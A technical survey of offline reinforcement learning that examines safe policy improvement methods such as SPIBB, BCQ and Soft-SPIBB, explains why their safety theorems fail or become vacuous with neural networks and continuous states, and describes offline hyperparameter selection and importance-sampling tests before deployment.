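A proximal penalty is an uncertainty-aware penalty with the crudest possible estimate, which gives every state-action pair the maximum uncertainty no matter how often it appears in the data. A proximal method may therefore miss the optimal policy even with infinite data. On an eight-by-eight grid with up to 200,000 transitions, the uncertainty-aware method approached the best possible performance as the data grew, but the proximal method did not. In a simplified version of *Freeway*, a proximal method barely improved on imitation, while an algorithm with no safeguard was close to optimal on moderately exploratory data.

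Buckman and colleagues put BCQ, BEAR and SPIBB in the proximal family. BCQ fits because it bars rare actions however large the dataset grows. SPIBB with exact counts also constrains the policy, but it does not fit because its constraint weakens with more data. As the dataset grows, every action the baseline ever takes passes the fixed threshold in every state the baseline keeps visiting, and the constraint disappears. The soft version of SPIBB also permits larger changes as counts rise.

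With a neural network, this advantage depends on the estimator. The *Seaquest* ablation suggests that deep-SPIBB can lose the advantage and behave like a proximal method.

### The case for support constraints

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues considered proximal methods the only theoretically motivated option for neural networks, because nobody knew how to compute a network's uncertainty properly. Uncertainty estimators have since improved, but a clone of the behaviour policy is still easier to train, and the user can check its accuracy against held-out actions.

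Fujimoto and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates as an alternative to BCQ. They trained ensembles of four and ten Q-networks on a million expert transitions, and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. A perfect uncertainty estimate would have led the policy to imitate the expert. Both ensembles kept the value estimates stable, but neither led the policy to imitate the expert, and BCQ did much better. Larger ensembles have since produced strong results with other training targets, so the experiment shows a weakness of small ensembles, not of the whole approach.

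Support constraints also handle continuous actions, whereas SPIBB's rule needs a finite list of actions. They do not need the baseline's true probabilities, which may be unavailable if the data come from people or from several policies. On Atari, deep-SPIBB was only slightly better than BCQ, despite its additional uncertainty estimate. If that estimate is poor, using BCQ instead loses very little performance.

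### Successors and recent benchmarks

*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced SPOT, which replaces BEAR's indirect comparison of samples with an explicit density estimate. A VAE estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action, and a term in the training objective discourages unlikely actions. The term works with standard algorithms and leaves the policy network unchanged, so the trained agent can continue learning online.

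*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing support constraints, including SPOT, are still too conservative. It applies a fixed penalty outside the support and none inside, so the policy is free to choose the best action within the support. This is close to discrete BCQ's threshold rule, but for continuous control. Like discrete BCQ, it doesn't account for how often a state occurs, because the penalty depends on the action's density given the state.

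In the 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, BCQ's average score was well below those of CQL and the ensemble penalties, so it is no longer competitive on that measure, although it kept up on the walking robot's expert data, where imitation is enough. SPOT's claim to state-of-the-art results dates from 2022, and BEAR's best results come from comparisons with 2019 algorithms, so we can't infer from them how either method ranks against the ensemble methods of 2026. Average scores like these are also a poor guide for someone with a working baseline.

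### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each type of problem. SPIBB is the natural first choice if the baseline's probabilities are known, the action set is small and discrete, and the uncertainty estimate has passed a test against known counts. Without such an estimate, SPIBB loses its main advantage over BCQ.

| Actions | Data coverage | Access to the baseline | Uncertainty estimate | Method to try first |
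|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | At least two well-sampled actions in many states | True probabilities | Accurate | SPIBB-DQN or Soft-SPIBB-DQN |
| Short list | Rarely more than one well-sampled action per state | True probabilities | Accurate | Soft-SPIBB-DQN, or keep the baseline and collect more varied data |
| Short list | Many rare states | Recorded actions only | Accurate | Joint-density filter |
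| Short list | Similar amounts of data in most states | Recorded actions only | Poor or untested | Discrete BCQ, or deep-SPIBB with a small error budget |
| Continuous | Mostly good behaviour, with some noise | Recorded actions only | Poor or untested | BCQ, with a state filter if some states are rare |
| Continuous | Random or mediocre behaviour | Recorded actions only | Poor or untested | BEAR or SPOT |
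| Continuous | Varied behaviour | Not needed | Accurate ensemble | Ensemble value penalty |

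## Checking which parts of the safety guarantee still hold

The safety theorem for SPIBB covers finite problems with exact counts. SPIBB-DQN and its successors keep the rule for changing the policy but drop most of the conditions under which Laroche and colleagues proved it safe. The proof has three steps.

1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated next-state probabilities of every well-sampled pair differ from the true ones by at most $e$ in total.
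2. Errors of this size change the value of any policy that copies the baseline on the bootstrapped set by at most $2eV_{max}/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The new policy and the baseline both copy the baseline there, so the estimated gap between them is wrong by at most twice that amount, $4eV_{max}/(1-\gamma)$.

Here $e$ is the square-root factor in the theorem's formula, $\sqrt{(2|S|\ln 2 + 2\ln(2|S||A|/\delta))/N_\wedge}$.

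The table lists the premises behind these steps.

| Premise | Use in the proof | With continuous states and a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Keeps $e$ finite | Fails |
| Independent samples of the same pair | Makes the estimates converge to the truth | Fails, because no pair recurs |
| Exact counts | Shows which pairs have an error of at most $e$ | Fails, because pseudo-counts can be too high |
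| An exactly solved estimated model | Gives the estimated improvement | Fails, because training is approximate |
| Data collected by the baseline | Matches the recorded behaviour to the policy's fallback | Can still hold |
| A known baseline | Lets the new policy copy it | Can still hold |

### Continuous states make the bound infinite

The proof measures the total difference between two distributions. This is twice the largest gap in the probability they assign to any one set of states, as Simão and colleagues explain in a related proof. There are $2^{|S|}$ such sets, and the inequality has to hold for all of them. Because this number enters $e$ through a logarithm, $e$ grows roughly as the square root of the number of states.

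Dividing each of the helicopter's four state variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells. With $N_\wedge = 5$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a maximum return of 10, the error term is about 21,000. Halving the interval width gives 16 times as many cells and raises the error term to about 84,000. The term grows without limit as the cells shrink towards continuous states.

Images have the same problem, even though there are finitely many of them. There are about $10^{17,000}$ possible greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 shades.

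### Pooling similar states adds a permanent bias

In a finite problem, every record of a pair comes from the same distribution, so the error of their average shrinks as one over the square root of the count. A pseudo-count adds up records from neighbouring states, each with its own distribution. Suppose the quantity of interest changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the estimator uses records within a width $w$. The typical error is then at most about

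$$L\,w + \frac{c}{\sqrt{\tilde N}}$$

where $c$ depends on the noise. More data reduce only the second term.

The first term can be large. The risk that the helicopter's motor melts rises from 16 per cent at a velocity of 0.85 to 84 per cent at 0.95. If the data contain a million records of forward thrust at 0.85 and none nearer the limit, an estimate for 0.95 that pools those records is still wrong by 68 percentage points.

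The user can remove the bias by narrowing the width as the dataset grows, but a narrower width leaves fewer neighbours. With the best balance between the two terms, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/(m+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $m$ is the number of variables in the space. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many records with the helicopter's four variables, but only four times as many in a table.

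Errors in the counts threaten the safety guarantee only when the counts are too high. If a count is too low, SPIBB copies the baseline and may miss a gain. If counts are too high by up to a factor of $k$, the formula must use $N_\wedge/k$ in place of $N_\wedge$, and the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$. A proven limit on $k$ would therefore keep this part of the proof valid, with a known bound. Neither pseudo-counts nor ensembles have such a limit on images or continuous states, and $k$ is infinite for an action with no records.

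### Shared weights spread errors

A table stores the value of each state-action pair separately, so one bad record affects only its own pair and the pairs that lead to it. A network shares weights across pairs, so a bad record can also affect pairs that are unrelated to it in the environment.

Take the smallest possible case, a network with a single weight $w$ that gives pair A the value $w$ and pair B the value $3w$. The true values are 1 and 3, so $w = 1$ fits both. Pair A has 99 records with an average return of 1, while pair B has a single record with a lucky return of 12. Training minimises

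$$99\,(w-1)^2 + (3w-12)^2$$

and the solution is $w = 1.25$. The estimate for A is now 25 per cent too high despite its 99 records.

SPIBB-DQN allows this error even if B is in the bootstrapped set, because it trains on every recorded transition. Dropping B's record would protect A, but the network would then have to extrapolate B's value entirely from other data. The training target would still use that value for every transition that leads to B's state.

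The second step of the proof does not require an exactly solved model, because it covers every policy that copies the baseline on the bootstrapped set, however badly that policy was trained. In a finite problem, a user could train a network, apply the SPIBB rule to its Q-values and compute the resulting policy's value in the estimated model. The theorem would then hold with that policy's own estimated improvement. The helicopter task has no such finite model, so the only estimate of the improvement comes from the network, and no theorem limits the network's error.

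### How the finite proof avoids the values of rare actions

The SPIBB-DQN target includes the Q-values of under-sampled actions. The proof would fail if it had to bound the error of each of these values separately, so Laroche and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of options. An option is a course of action that can last several steps, with rules for where it can start, what it does and when it ends.

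Every option in the proof begins with a well-sampled action. In each later state, the probability that the option ends is the total probability the baseline gives to the well-sampled actions there. If the option ends, the agent chooses a new one. Otherwise, the option continues with an under-sampled action, drawn in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.

In the four-action example state, the baseline gives the well-sampled actions 2 and 3 a total probability of 0.7. Suppose an earlier action has 20 records, all leading to this state. The option that starts with that action ends on arrival in 14 of them and continues through action 1 or action 4 in the other six. The proof treats all 20 records as samples of the whole option's outcome, so it does not require a separate value for action 4, which has only four records.

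SPIBB-DQN needs the value of actions that are rare in the data, and a network's estimate of that value could be wrong by any amount. Weighting the estimate by the baseline's probability of taking the action reduces the error but does not bound it.

A training target that followed the proof more closely would add up the recorded rewards until the baseline took a well-sampled action, and use a Q-value only from that point. This would replace the least reliable Q-values with observed rewards, but each target would be noisier. The data would also have to be complete sequences collected by the baseline, whereas SPIBB-DQN uses single transitions.

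### Where the data and the baseline come from

According to a footnote to the proof, the options match the dataset only if the baseline collected it. Using a neural network does not affect this premise, and a user can meet it by recording the baseline's own decisions.

The grid experiment with data from a random policy gives some idea of what happens when the premise is broken. Both versions of SPIBB clearly outperformed the other algorithms, but they were not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less. The deep-SPIBB experiments depart further from the premise. Some of their datasets mix several agents, so the cloned baseline is an average of policies that nobody had chosen to deploy.

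A cloned baseline weakens both the theorem and the results. For finite problems, Simão and colleagues prove that replacing the true baseline with the recorded action frequencies adds $2\delta'$ to the permitted probability of failure and the following amount to the tolerance, where $n$ is the number of trajectories:

$$\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

On the 25-state grid, with 1,000 trajectories and $\delta' = 0.025$, this adds about 16, and no choice of $N_\wedge$ reduces it. On the helicopter, exact frequencies are useless, so a neural network has to imitate the baseline. This clone beat the true baseline's average in only 0.2 per cent of runs with 3,000 transitions and 3.2 per cent with 10,000. Using the clone instead of the true probabilities made SPIBB-DQN much less reliable on the smaller datasets and slightly less reliable on the larger ones.

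### The bound was loose before any network

The theorem says little at practical thresholds even when every premise holds. The grid has 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. With $N_\wedge = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{34.7 + 16.6}{20}} = 1.60, \qquad \frac{4\,e\,V_{max}}{1-\gamma} = 80 \times 1.60 = 128$$

The baseline scores 0.4 on this grid and no policy can score below zero, so the largest possible loss is 0.4. If we ignore any estimated improvement, the theorem rules out a loss of that size only when $N_\wedge$ is above about 2 million. Removing the factor $2^{25}$ would lower the error term only from 128 to 73.

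Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so with an error of 1.60 we know almost nothing about where an action leads. Laroche and colleagues call the earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues trivial because its error would have been 2 in all of the Laroche experiments. But the formula Laroche and colleagues use also gives more than 2 on the grid at $N_\wedge = 10$.

Yet SPIBB was safe on this grid at $N_\wedge = 20$, judging by the worst 1 per cent of 100,000 runs. The theorem cannot explain that result, because its limit on the loss is enormous. That limit holds for every finite problem that meets the theorem's premises, including problems designed to mislead the algorithm. The experiments show that losses were small or rare in particular environments, but these results do not extend to others.

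Laroche and colleagues blur this distinction once. On random problems with a very good baseline, some of SPIBB's worst runs lost about half the gap between the baseline and the optimal policy. They describe this loss as "actually predicted by the theory". But with 50 states, a threshold of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 236. Returns never exceed 1 in these problems, so any result would satisfy the bound.

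Scholl and colleagues did a similar calculation in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* for Wet Chicken, the boat game with 25 states and five actions. Its returns range from 0 to 80. The formula requires about 2.07 million records per state-action pair to guarantee a loss of at most 8 with 95 per cent confidence. The paper gives 1,832,114, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.95 instead of 0.05. The threshold that performed best in the same game was 7. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of their test of the bounds because it would have returned the baseline with a threshold in the millions.

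### The failed proof for Soft-SPIBB

Nadjahi and colleagues described Soft-SPIBB as "provably-safe". Their proof for the full algorithm assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast. After any state-action pair, the expected uncertainty of the next pair under the baseline must be at most $\kappa$ times that of the current pair, for some constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$.

Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in a simple problem. One state has a single action, which leads with equal probability to one of several final states. Suppose there are two final states and 100 records, 50 for each. The uncertainty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$ in the first state and $1/\sqrt{50} = 0.14$ in each final state, so it grows by a factor of 1.41. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption limits this factor to 1.05.

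Any environment where outcomes branch spreads the data out in this way. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption at every pair, and the original experiments used a discount factor of 0.95.

The refutation invalidates the proof but does not show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. The counterexample has only one action, so the learned policy must be the same as the baseline and cannot perform worse. Soft-SPIBB's good results in its worst runs are still experimental evidence of safety.

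A second theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues is easier to repair. It applies to policies that stay within the error budget and, according to the baseline's estimated Q-values, are at least as good as the baseline in every state. Soft-SPIBB meets the second condition only if it stops after one round of improvement. The proof also applied an inequality for averages of independent samples to Q-values from the estimated model, which are not such averages.

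Scholl and colleagues replaced these Q-values with the average return actually recorded after each visit to a pair. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, works like Soft-SPIBB but also checks that the new policy is at least as good as the baseline by this measure in every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from any starting state is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\, G_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

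where $G_{max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The uncertainty estimate in the constraint also has to contain the logarithmic factor from the inequality, $\sqrt{2\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)/N(s,a)}$, so a plain $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ is not enough. This factor has no $2^{|S|}$, because the proof limits errors in returns instead of errors in whole distributions.

The theorem requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. Two visits close together in one trajectory share most of their later rewards, so their returns are not independent. The Wet Chicken data form one long trajectory, so the condition can hold only approximately.

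The next table shows the mean performance over the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs on Wet Chicken. The baseline scored 29.5 and the best possible policy scored 43.1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the repaired algorithm had a guaranteed minimum of 21.5 at every dataset size. Its second version uses a tighter inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns. DUIPI, the penalty method that estimates the variance of Q-values, computes its own minimum from the data.

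| Steps in the dataset | Repaired algorithm | With the tighter inequality | DUIPI | DUIPI's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds held in every run, which suggests that they are too loose. DUIPI gives a much tighter minimum, but it assumes normally distributed Q-values and ignores correlations between state-action pairs. Even in this game with 125 pairs, the repaired algorithm needed hundreds of thousands of steps to gain much while keeping a meaningful bound.

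When Scholl and colleagues chose settings for performance alone, they used $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 1$ on the same game. With these values, the theorem bounds the loss at 800 with a probability of at least zero, so it guarantees nothing. At such settings, the repaired algorithm performed slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB.

### What survives

The fallback to the baseline still works fully if the baseline's true probabilities are available, because the most cautious setting copies them regardless of what the network has learned. If only a clone of the baseline is available, the policy copies the clone's probabilities instead.

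The limit on how much the policy can change in each state also still holds, because the algorithm enforces it when choosing an action, and software can check it at every decision. But even a small change can be harmful in a state where one wrong action is disastrous.

Part of the repaired theorem also carries over to continuous states. It starts from an identity that holds for any two policies:

$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big)\, Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$$

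Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ under the new policy, which adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ over all states. With continuous states, an integral replaces the outer sum. Suppose the error in each estimated Q-value of the baseline is at most $k\,u(s,a)$, and the new policy looks at least as good as the baseline in every state. Its true loss is then at most

$$\frac{k\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

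The number of states does not appear. It matters in the finite proof only because that proof has to establish a value of $k$ for all state-action pairs at once.

In this result, the uncertainty estimate's role is to bound the error in the baseline's Q-values wherever the new policy goes. An estimator can rank states well by familiarity and still fail to do this. The argument also applies to only one round of improvement, so Deep-SPIBB comes closest to it in its one-step form, with a training budget of zero.

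No one has proved a value of $k$ for neural estimates, and even a proven value might not give a useful bound. For example, with $k = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the budget of 0.6 that Simão and colleagues used for 10,000 helicopter transitions, the permitted loss is 6, more than twice the baseline's average score of 2.27.

### A good heuristic or an empty bound

The case for using SPIBB without a guarantee is that the guarantee never affected the results. Every good result on the grid and the boat game came from thresholds at which the theorem places no limit on the loss. A meaningful bound would require a threshold in the millions, and the algorithm would then return the baseline policy. On Wet Chicken, the unproved variant that counts only increases in probability beat the repaired algorithm on bad runs, which a safety guarantee is supposed to prevent.

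The opposing worry is that users will trust the word "safe" too much. In *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that practitioners may adopt methods like their own algorithm, deep-SPIBB, where the stakes are too high, "under a false impression of safety". They do not claim to have made deep offline learning safe.

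The history of Soft-SPIBB gives some support to this worry. According to Scholl and colleagues, two later works, one of them a doctoral thesis on autonomous driving, repeated the incorrect safety claim. That claim concerned finite problems, where errors are easiest to find. A reader who sees "safe policy improvement" in the name of a neural algorithm could easily assume that its theorem also covers neural networks.

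Both arguments are sound. The experiments are a good reason to prefer SPIBB-DQN to plain DQN when a working baseline exists, but they don't justify deploying its policy without further evidence about that policy, because neither the theorem nor a few small simulated tasks can show how it will perform in a new environment.

### Guarantees beyond tables

Some guarantees do cover large state spaces, but they replace the finite table with other strong assumptions. The best understood case is a linear model, in which a known list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each pair, and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The uncertainty estimate is then

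$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_j \phi(s_j,a_j)\,\phi(s_j,a_j)^\top$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ adds up the features of all recorded pairs, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes it invertible. If each pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the formula gives $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)+\lambda}$, which is almost the usual count-based estimate. With fewer features than pairs, a pair with no records can still have low uncertainty, because records of other pairs can be used to estimate the value of its features.

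Jin and colleagues use this estimate as a value penalty and prove a bound that depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The bound limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one, and it is small only if the data cover what the optimal policy would do. A user could take a network's last hidden layer as the features, but the proof requires features that are fixed in advance and in which the environment is linear. A network learns its features from the same data, and nothing ensures that the environment is linear in them.

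The joint-density filter by Liu and colleagues also has a guarantee that holds with function approximation. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that stays where the data are dense enough. The proof requires an accurate density estimate and a class of functions that can closely represent the result of every filtered Bellman update. Both conditions are hard to check when the inputs are images. The bound weakens as the user lowers the density threshold to permit more actions.

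A third approach, high-confidence policy improvement, needs no model of the environment. It uses importance sampling, which reweights each recorded return by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the baseline's, multiplied over all steps. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage over SPIBB, since its guarantees also hold with infinitely many states. But the weights become extreme over long episodes. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.9 where the baseline takes it with probability 0.5, a trajectory with that action at all 20 steps has a weight of about 127,000, and the baseline produces such a trajectory only about once in a million episodes. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with episode length.

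Recent work on safe policy improvement with provable guarantees has mostly kept to finite models and used the data more efficiently. Engelen and colleagues use known relationships between transition probabilities. If a robot slips with the same unknown probability in every square of a grid, 20 records from each of 25 squares give 500 records for estimating that probability. This pools data as a pseudo-count does, but without the bias, because the user knows that the squares share the same distribution. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, a filter that blocks actions too likely to lead to states marked as dangerous. The shield addresses a risk that the original theorem does not cover, but it needs a finite model and a list of the dangerous states.

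## Setting the hyperparameters and testing the policy before deployment

No theorem usefully bounds the loss of a neural SPIBB policy, so the user must choose the hyperparameters carefully and then test the policy on data not used in training. The user must do both without running the policy in the environment.

### What the user has to set

| Setting | Used by | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Count threshold $N_\wedge$ | SPIBB-DQN | 1 to 10 on the helicopter |
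| Similarity width $w$ | Distance-based pseudo-counts | 0.2 or 1, depending on the paper |
| Training budget $\epsilon_{train}$ | Deep-SPIBB | 0.1 to 3 on Cartpole and Catch, 0.001 to 0.1 on Atari |
| Acting budget $\epsilon_{eval}$ | Generalised deep-SPIBB | 0.001 to 1 on Cartpole and Catch, 0.0001 to 0.1 on Atari |
| Ensemble size | Deep-SPIBB | 5 networks with 64 outputs each |
| Scale of $u$ | Deep-SPIBB | Mean of $u$ on a batch of training data |

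Rescaling $u$ makes the budgets relative to the average uncertainty, but they still do not transfer between tasks. The largest training budget for Atari equals the smallest one for Cartpole and Catch, so a user with a new task has to search over several orders of magnitude.

The acting budget takes the least compute to vary because it does not affect training. Four training budgets and four acting budgets give 16 policies from only four trained Q-networks. Changing $N_\wedge$ or $w$ changes the training target, so each value needs its own network. In the sweeps on *Seaquest* and *Pong* in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the best acting budget stayed about the same across training budgets.

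### How the published results chose their settings

The SPIBB papers compared settings by running the policies in the environment. Laroche and colleagues trained on the complete dataset, without a validation set, and tested every threshold in the simulator. For deep-SPIBB, Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran 50 episodes with each of four settings and reported the best. A user who copied this procedure would run 200 episodes with untested policies before deployment, including 50 with the least cautious setting. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call tuning without such runs an open challenge.

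The problem extends well beyond SPIBB. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out that in many offline RL papers, researchers tune their algorithms through online evaluation without reporting how much they used. They separate "zero-shot" offline learning, in which the first trained policy is deployed directly, from methods that train several policies and select one by running them. Most published scores come from the second kind of method.

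Online selection can take a lot of interaction. On four simulated robot tasks in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025), a tuning algorithm needed between 5,000 and 36,000 online samples to match settings chosen from offline data alone. On a fifth task, it did not match those settings within its budget.

### Ranking policies from data alone

The simplest offline statistic is the trained Q-network's average value. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) used it to choose settings for a policy that holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. When each policy was then run for 100 simulated episodes, the policies fell into two clear groups, and the average value distinguished the good group from the bad one.

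This estimated value is a poor basis for choosing the SPIBB threshold. In a finite problem, a lower threshold permits every policy that a higher one permits and usually some others, so lowering it can never reduce the best estimated value. A user who picks the threshold with the highest value will therefore end up at $N_\wedge = 0$, which is plain DQN. To compare the policies usefully, the user has to evaluate them on data that was not used to train them.

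Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates the policy's performance by training a new Q-network and averaging its values over the starting states. The training target is the same as in Soft-SPIBB-DQN, except that the policy $\pi$ stays fixed. FQE assumes that the data cover the actions $\pi$ takes and that the network can represent the policy's Q-function. Small errors build up over long horizons. If every update is 0.05 too high, the final values are 0.5 too high at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 5 too high at $\gamma = 0.99$.

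Fellows and colleagues found that FQE's average absolute error on two simulated robots was 470 and 550, compared with 120 and 70 for their own method, and that FQE often overestimated returns when the dataset was small. FQE also has its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and network size. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the circularity in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*: if we use these algorithms to tune training, "who tunes their hyperparameters?"

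Comparing value estimates by their squared error on held-out transitions can favour the wrong one. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, which then earns 10, or state B, which earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the correct values are 5 for the action, 10 for A and 0 for B. These values give an error of 5 at the first step, because the next state is random, and no error at the second, so the mean squared error over both steps is 12.5. A wrong estimate that still values the action at 5, but A at 7.5 and B at 2.5, has an error of 2.5 at each step and a mean squared error of only 6.25. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that the squared error includes the variance of the target (the reward plus the estimated value of the next state), which depends on the estimate under test.

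Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid squaring the error with a rule called LSTD-Tournament. It multiplies each candidate's error by another candidate's value, averages the products over the data, and takes the largest absolute average as the candidate's score. The rule selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the example, the correct estimate scores 0, because its positive and negative errors cancel, and the wrong one scores 6.25. The guarantee requires the correct Q-function to be among the candidates, and it weakens when candidates are nearly proportional, as Q-functions from neighbouring hyperparameter settings can be.

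The newer rule by van der Laan and colleagues uses the differences between candidate value estimates and subtracts a penalty, so its guarantee holds even when some candidates are nearly identical or none is correct. It still requires either a stability condition on the data or an estimate of how often the new policy visits each state. Both rules select the best value estimate for a single policy, so a user with four policies must run the selection four times before comparing them.

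Another way to rank policies is to run them in a learned model of the environment. TOReL, the tuning method of Fellows and colleagues, trains an ensemble of models and adjusts it to minimise the sum of its prediction error and the disagreement between its members. It then runs every candidate policy in the models and picks the one with the highest median return. TOReL's ranking statistic had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true returns on six of ten tuning tasks, compared with four for FQE and one for importance sampling. Each experiment was run only once, so the difference between six and four is weak evidence that TOReL is better than FQE.

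A model also needs enough data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, notes that highly flexible simulators can be impractical with small datasets. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a simpler model that predicts outcomes from the nearest recorded transitions, but uses it to tune agents that keep learning after deployment. If such a model is combined with distance-based pseudo-counts, the two should use different distances, because errors in a shared distance would affect both and be hard to detect.

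### Importance sampling with a confidence bound

A ranking does not tell the user whether the best candidate beats the baseline. Importance sampling can. If $G$ is the return of a trajectory that the baseline collected and $w = \prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi_b(a_t|s_t)$ is its weight, the average of $wG$ estimates the new policy's performance without bias, provided the baseline's probabilities are correct. Subtracting the baseline's return from the same trajectory gives $D = (w-1)\,G$, whose average estimates the gain. A lower confidence bound on the gain is

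$$\bar D - t\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $s_D$ is the standard deviation of $D$, and $t$ is about 1.65 for 95 per cent confidence.

SPIBB suits this test unusually well because steps where the policy copies the baseline have a ratio of exactly 1 and add nothing to the variance. In a 200-step episode where the policy differs from the baseline at only one step, only that step's ratio adds to the variance.

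The following example uses invented success rates. Each episode passes once through the four-action state from the earlier sections and ends in success ($G=1$) or failure ($G=0$). SPIBB moves all of action 2's probability to action 3. The counts are for 500 held-out trajectories.

| Action | Baseline probability | SPIBB probability | Weight | Trajectories | Successes | $D$ after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
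| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 60 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.33 | 150 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

The baseline succeeded in 205 of the 500 episodes, a rate of 0.41. The estimate for SPIBB is $(10 + 2.33 \times 75 + 60)/500 = 0.49$, so the estimated gain is 0.08. The next table shows the decision for different numbers of trajectories with the same proportions.

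| Held-out trajectories | Estimated gain | Standard error | 95% lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.062 | −0.023 | Keep the baseline |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.044 | 0.008 | Deploy |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.028 | 0.035 | Deploy |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.048 | Deploy |

Real samples will not match the true rates exactly, so a policy with a true gain of 0.08 has an 80 per cent chance of passing with about 370 test trajectories and a 95 per cent chance with about 640. A gain of 0.02 requires roughly 16 times as many for the same chances. A user who holds out a fifth of the data needs a dataset of 1,850 trajectories to have 370 for testing.

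The bound assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of $D$, but it gives a looser lower bound, which is −0.048 with 500 trajectories and reaches zero only with about 1,270. For this reason, Laroche and colleagues used the version that assumes normality in their experiments. Even then, high-confidence policy improvement worked best on their grid at a confidence level of only 10 per cent.

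Testing several settings on the same trajectories makes the bound less reliable. If four policies are no better than the baseline, the chance that at least one passes at 95 per cent confidence can be as high as 20 per cent. The user can correct for this by dividing the permitted error by four, which lowers the bound at 500 trajectories from 0.035 to 0.018. Alternatively, the user can choose a setting on one set of trajectories and test only that setting on another.

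A cloned baseline can bias the result, and adding more trajectories does not correct this. For example, if the clone gives action 3 a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.3, that action's weight rises to 2.8 and the estimated success rate rises from 0.49 to 0.56.

### What long horizons do to the test

Each additional decision that the policy changes multiplies the spread of the weights. If an episode contains $k$ independent copies of the example state, the average squared weight is $1.93^k$ for SPIBB, $1.31^k$ for Soft-SPIBB with a budget of 0.2, and $5^k$ for the greedy policy. The table shows roughly how many trajectories are needed for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a total gain of 0.08, assuming for simplicity that every trajectory has a 45 per cent chance of success regardless of its weight.

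| Changed decisions per episode | Soft-SPIBB | SPIBB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 410 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 11,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 5,900 | 320,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 20 | 93,000 | 230 million | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |

A small error budget makes a policy safer and much easier to test. Importance sampling becomes impractical once the policy changes dozens of decisions per episode, and the normal approximation fails with fewer changes than that. The trajectories with the largest weights are also the rarest. If they tend to end in crashes with negative returns, a sample that misses them makes the policy look safer than it is.

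The alternative is to put a confidence interval around an FQE-type estimate by resampling the data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to do this in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. They used a cliff-walking grid, where each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 50, and the data came from a different policy than the one under test.

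| Trajectories | Width of the 95% interval | Share of intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 687 to 2,370 | 72 to 99% |
| 100 | 67 to 264 | 86 to 100% |
| 200 | about 5.5 | 88 to 94% |
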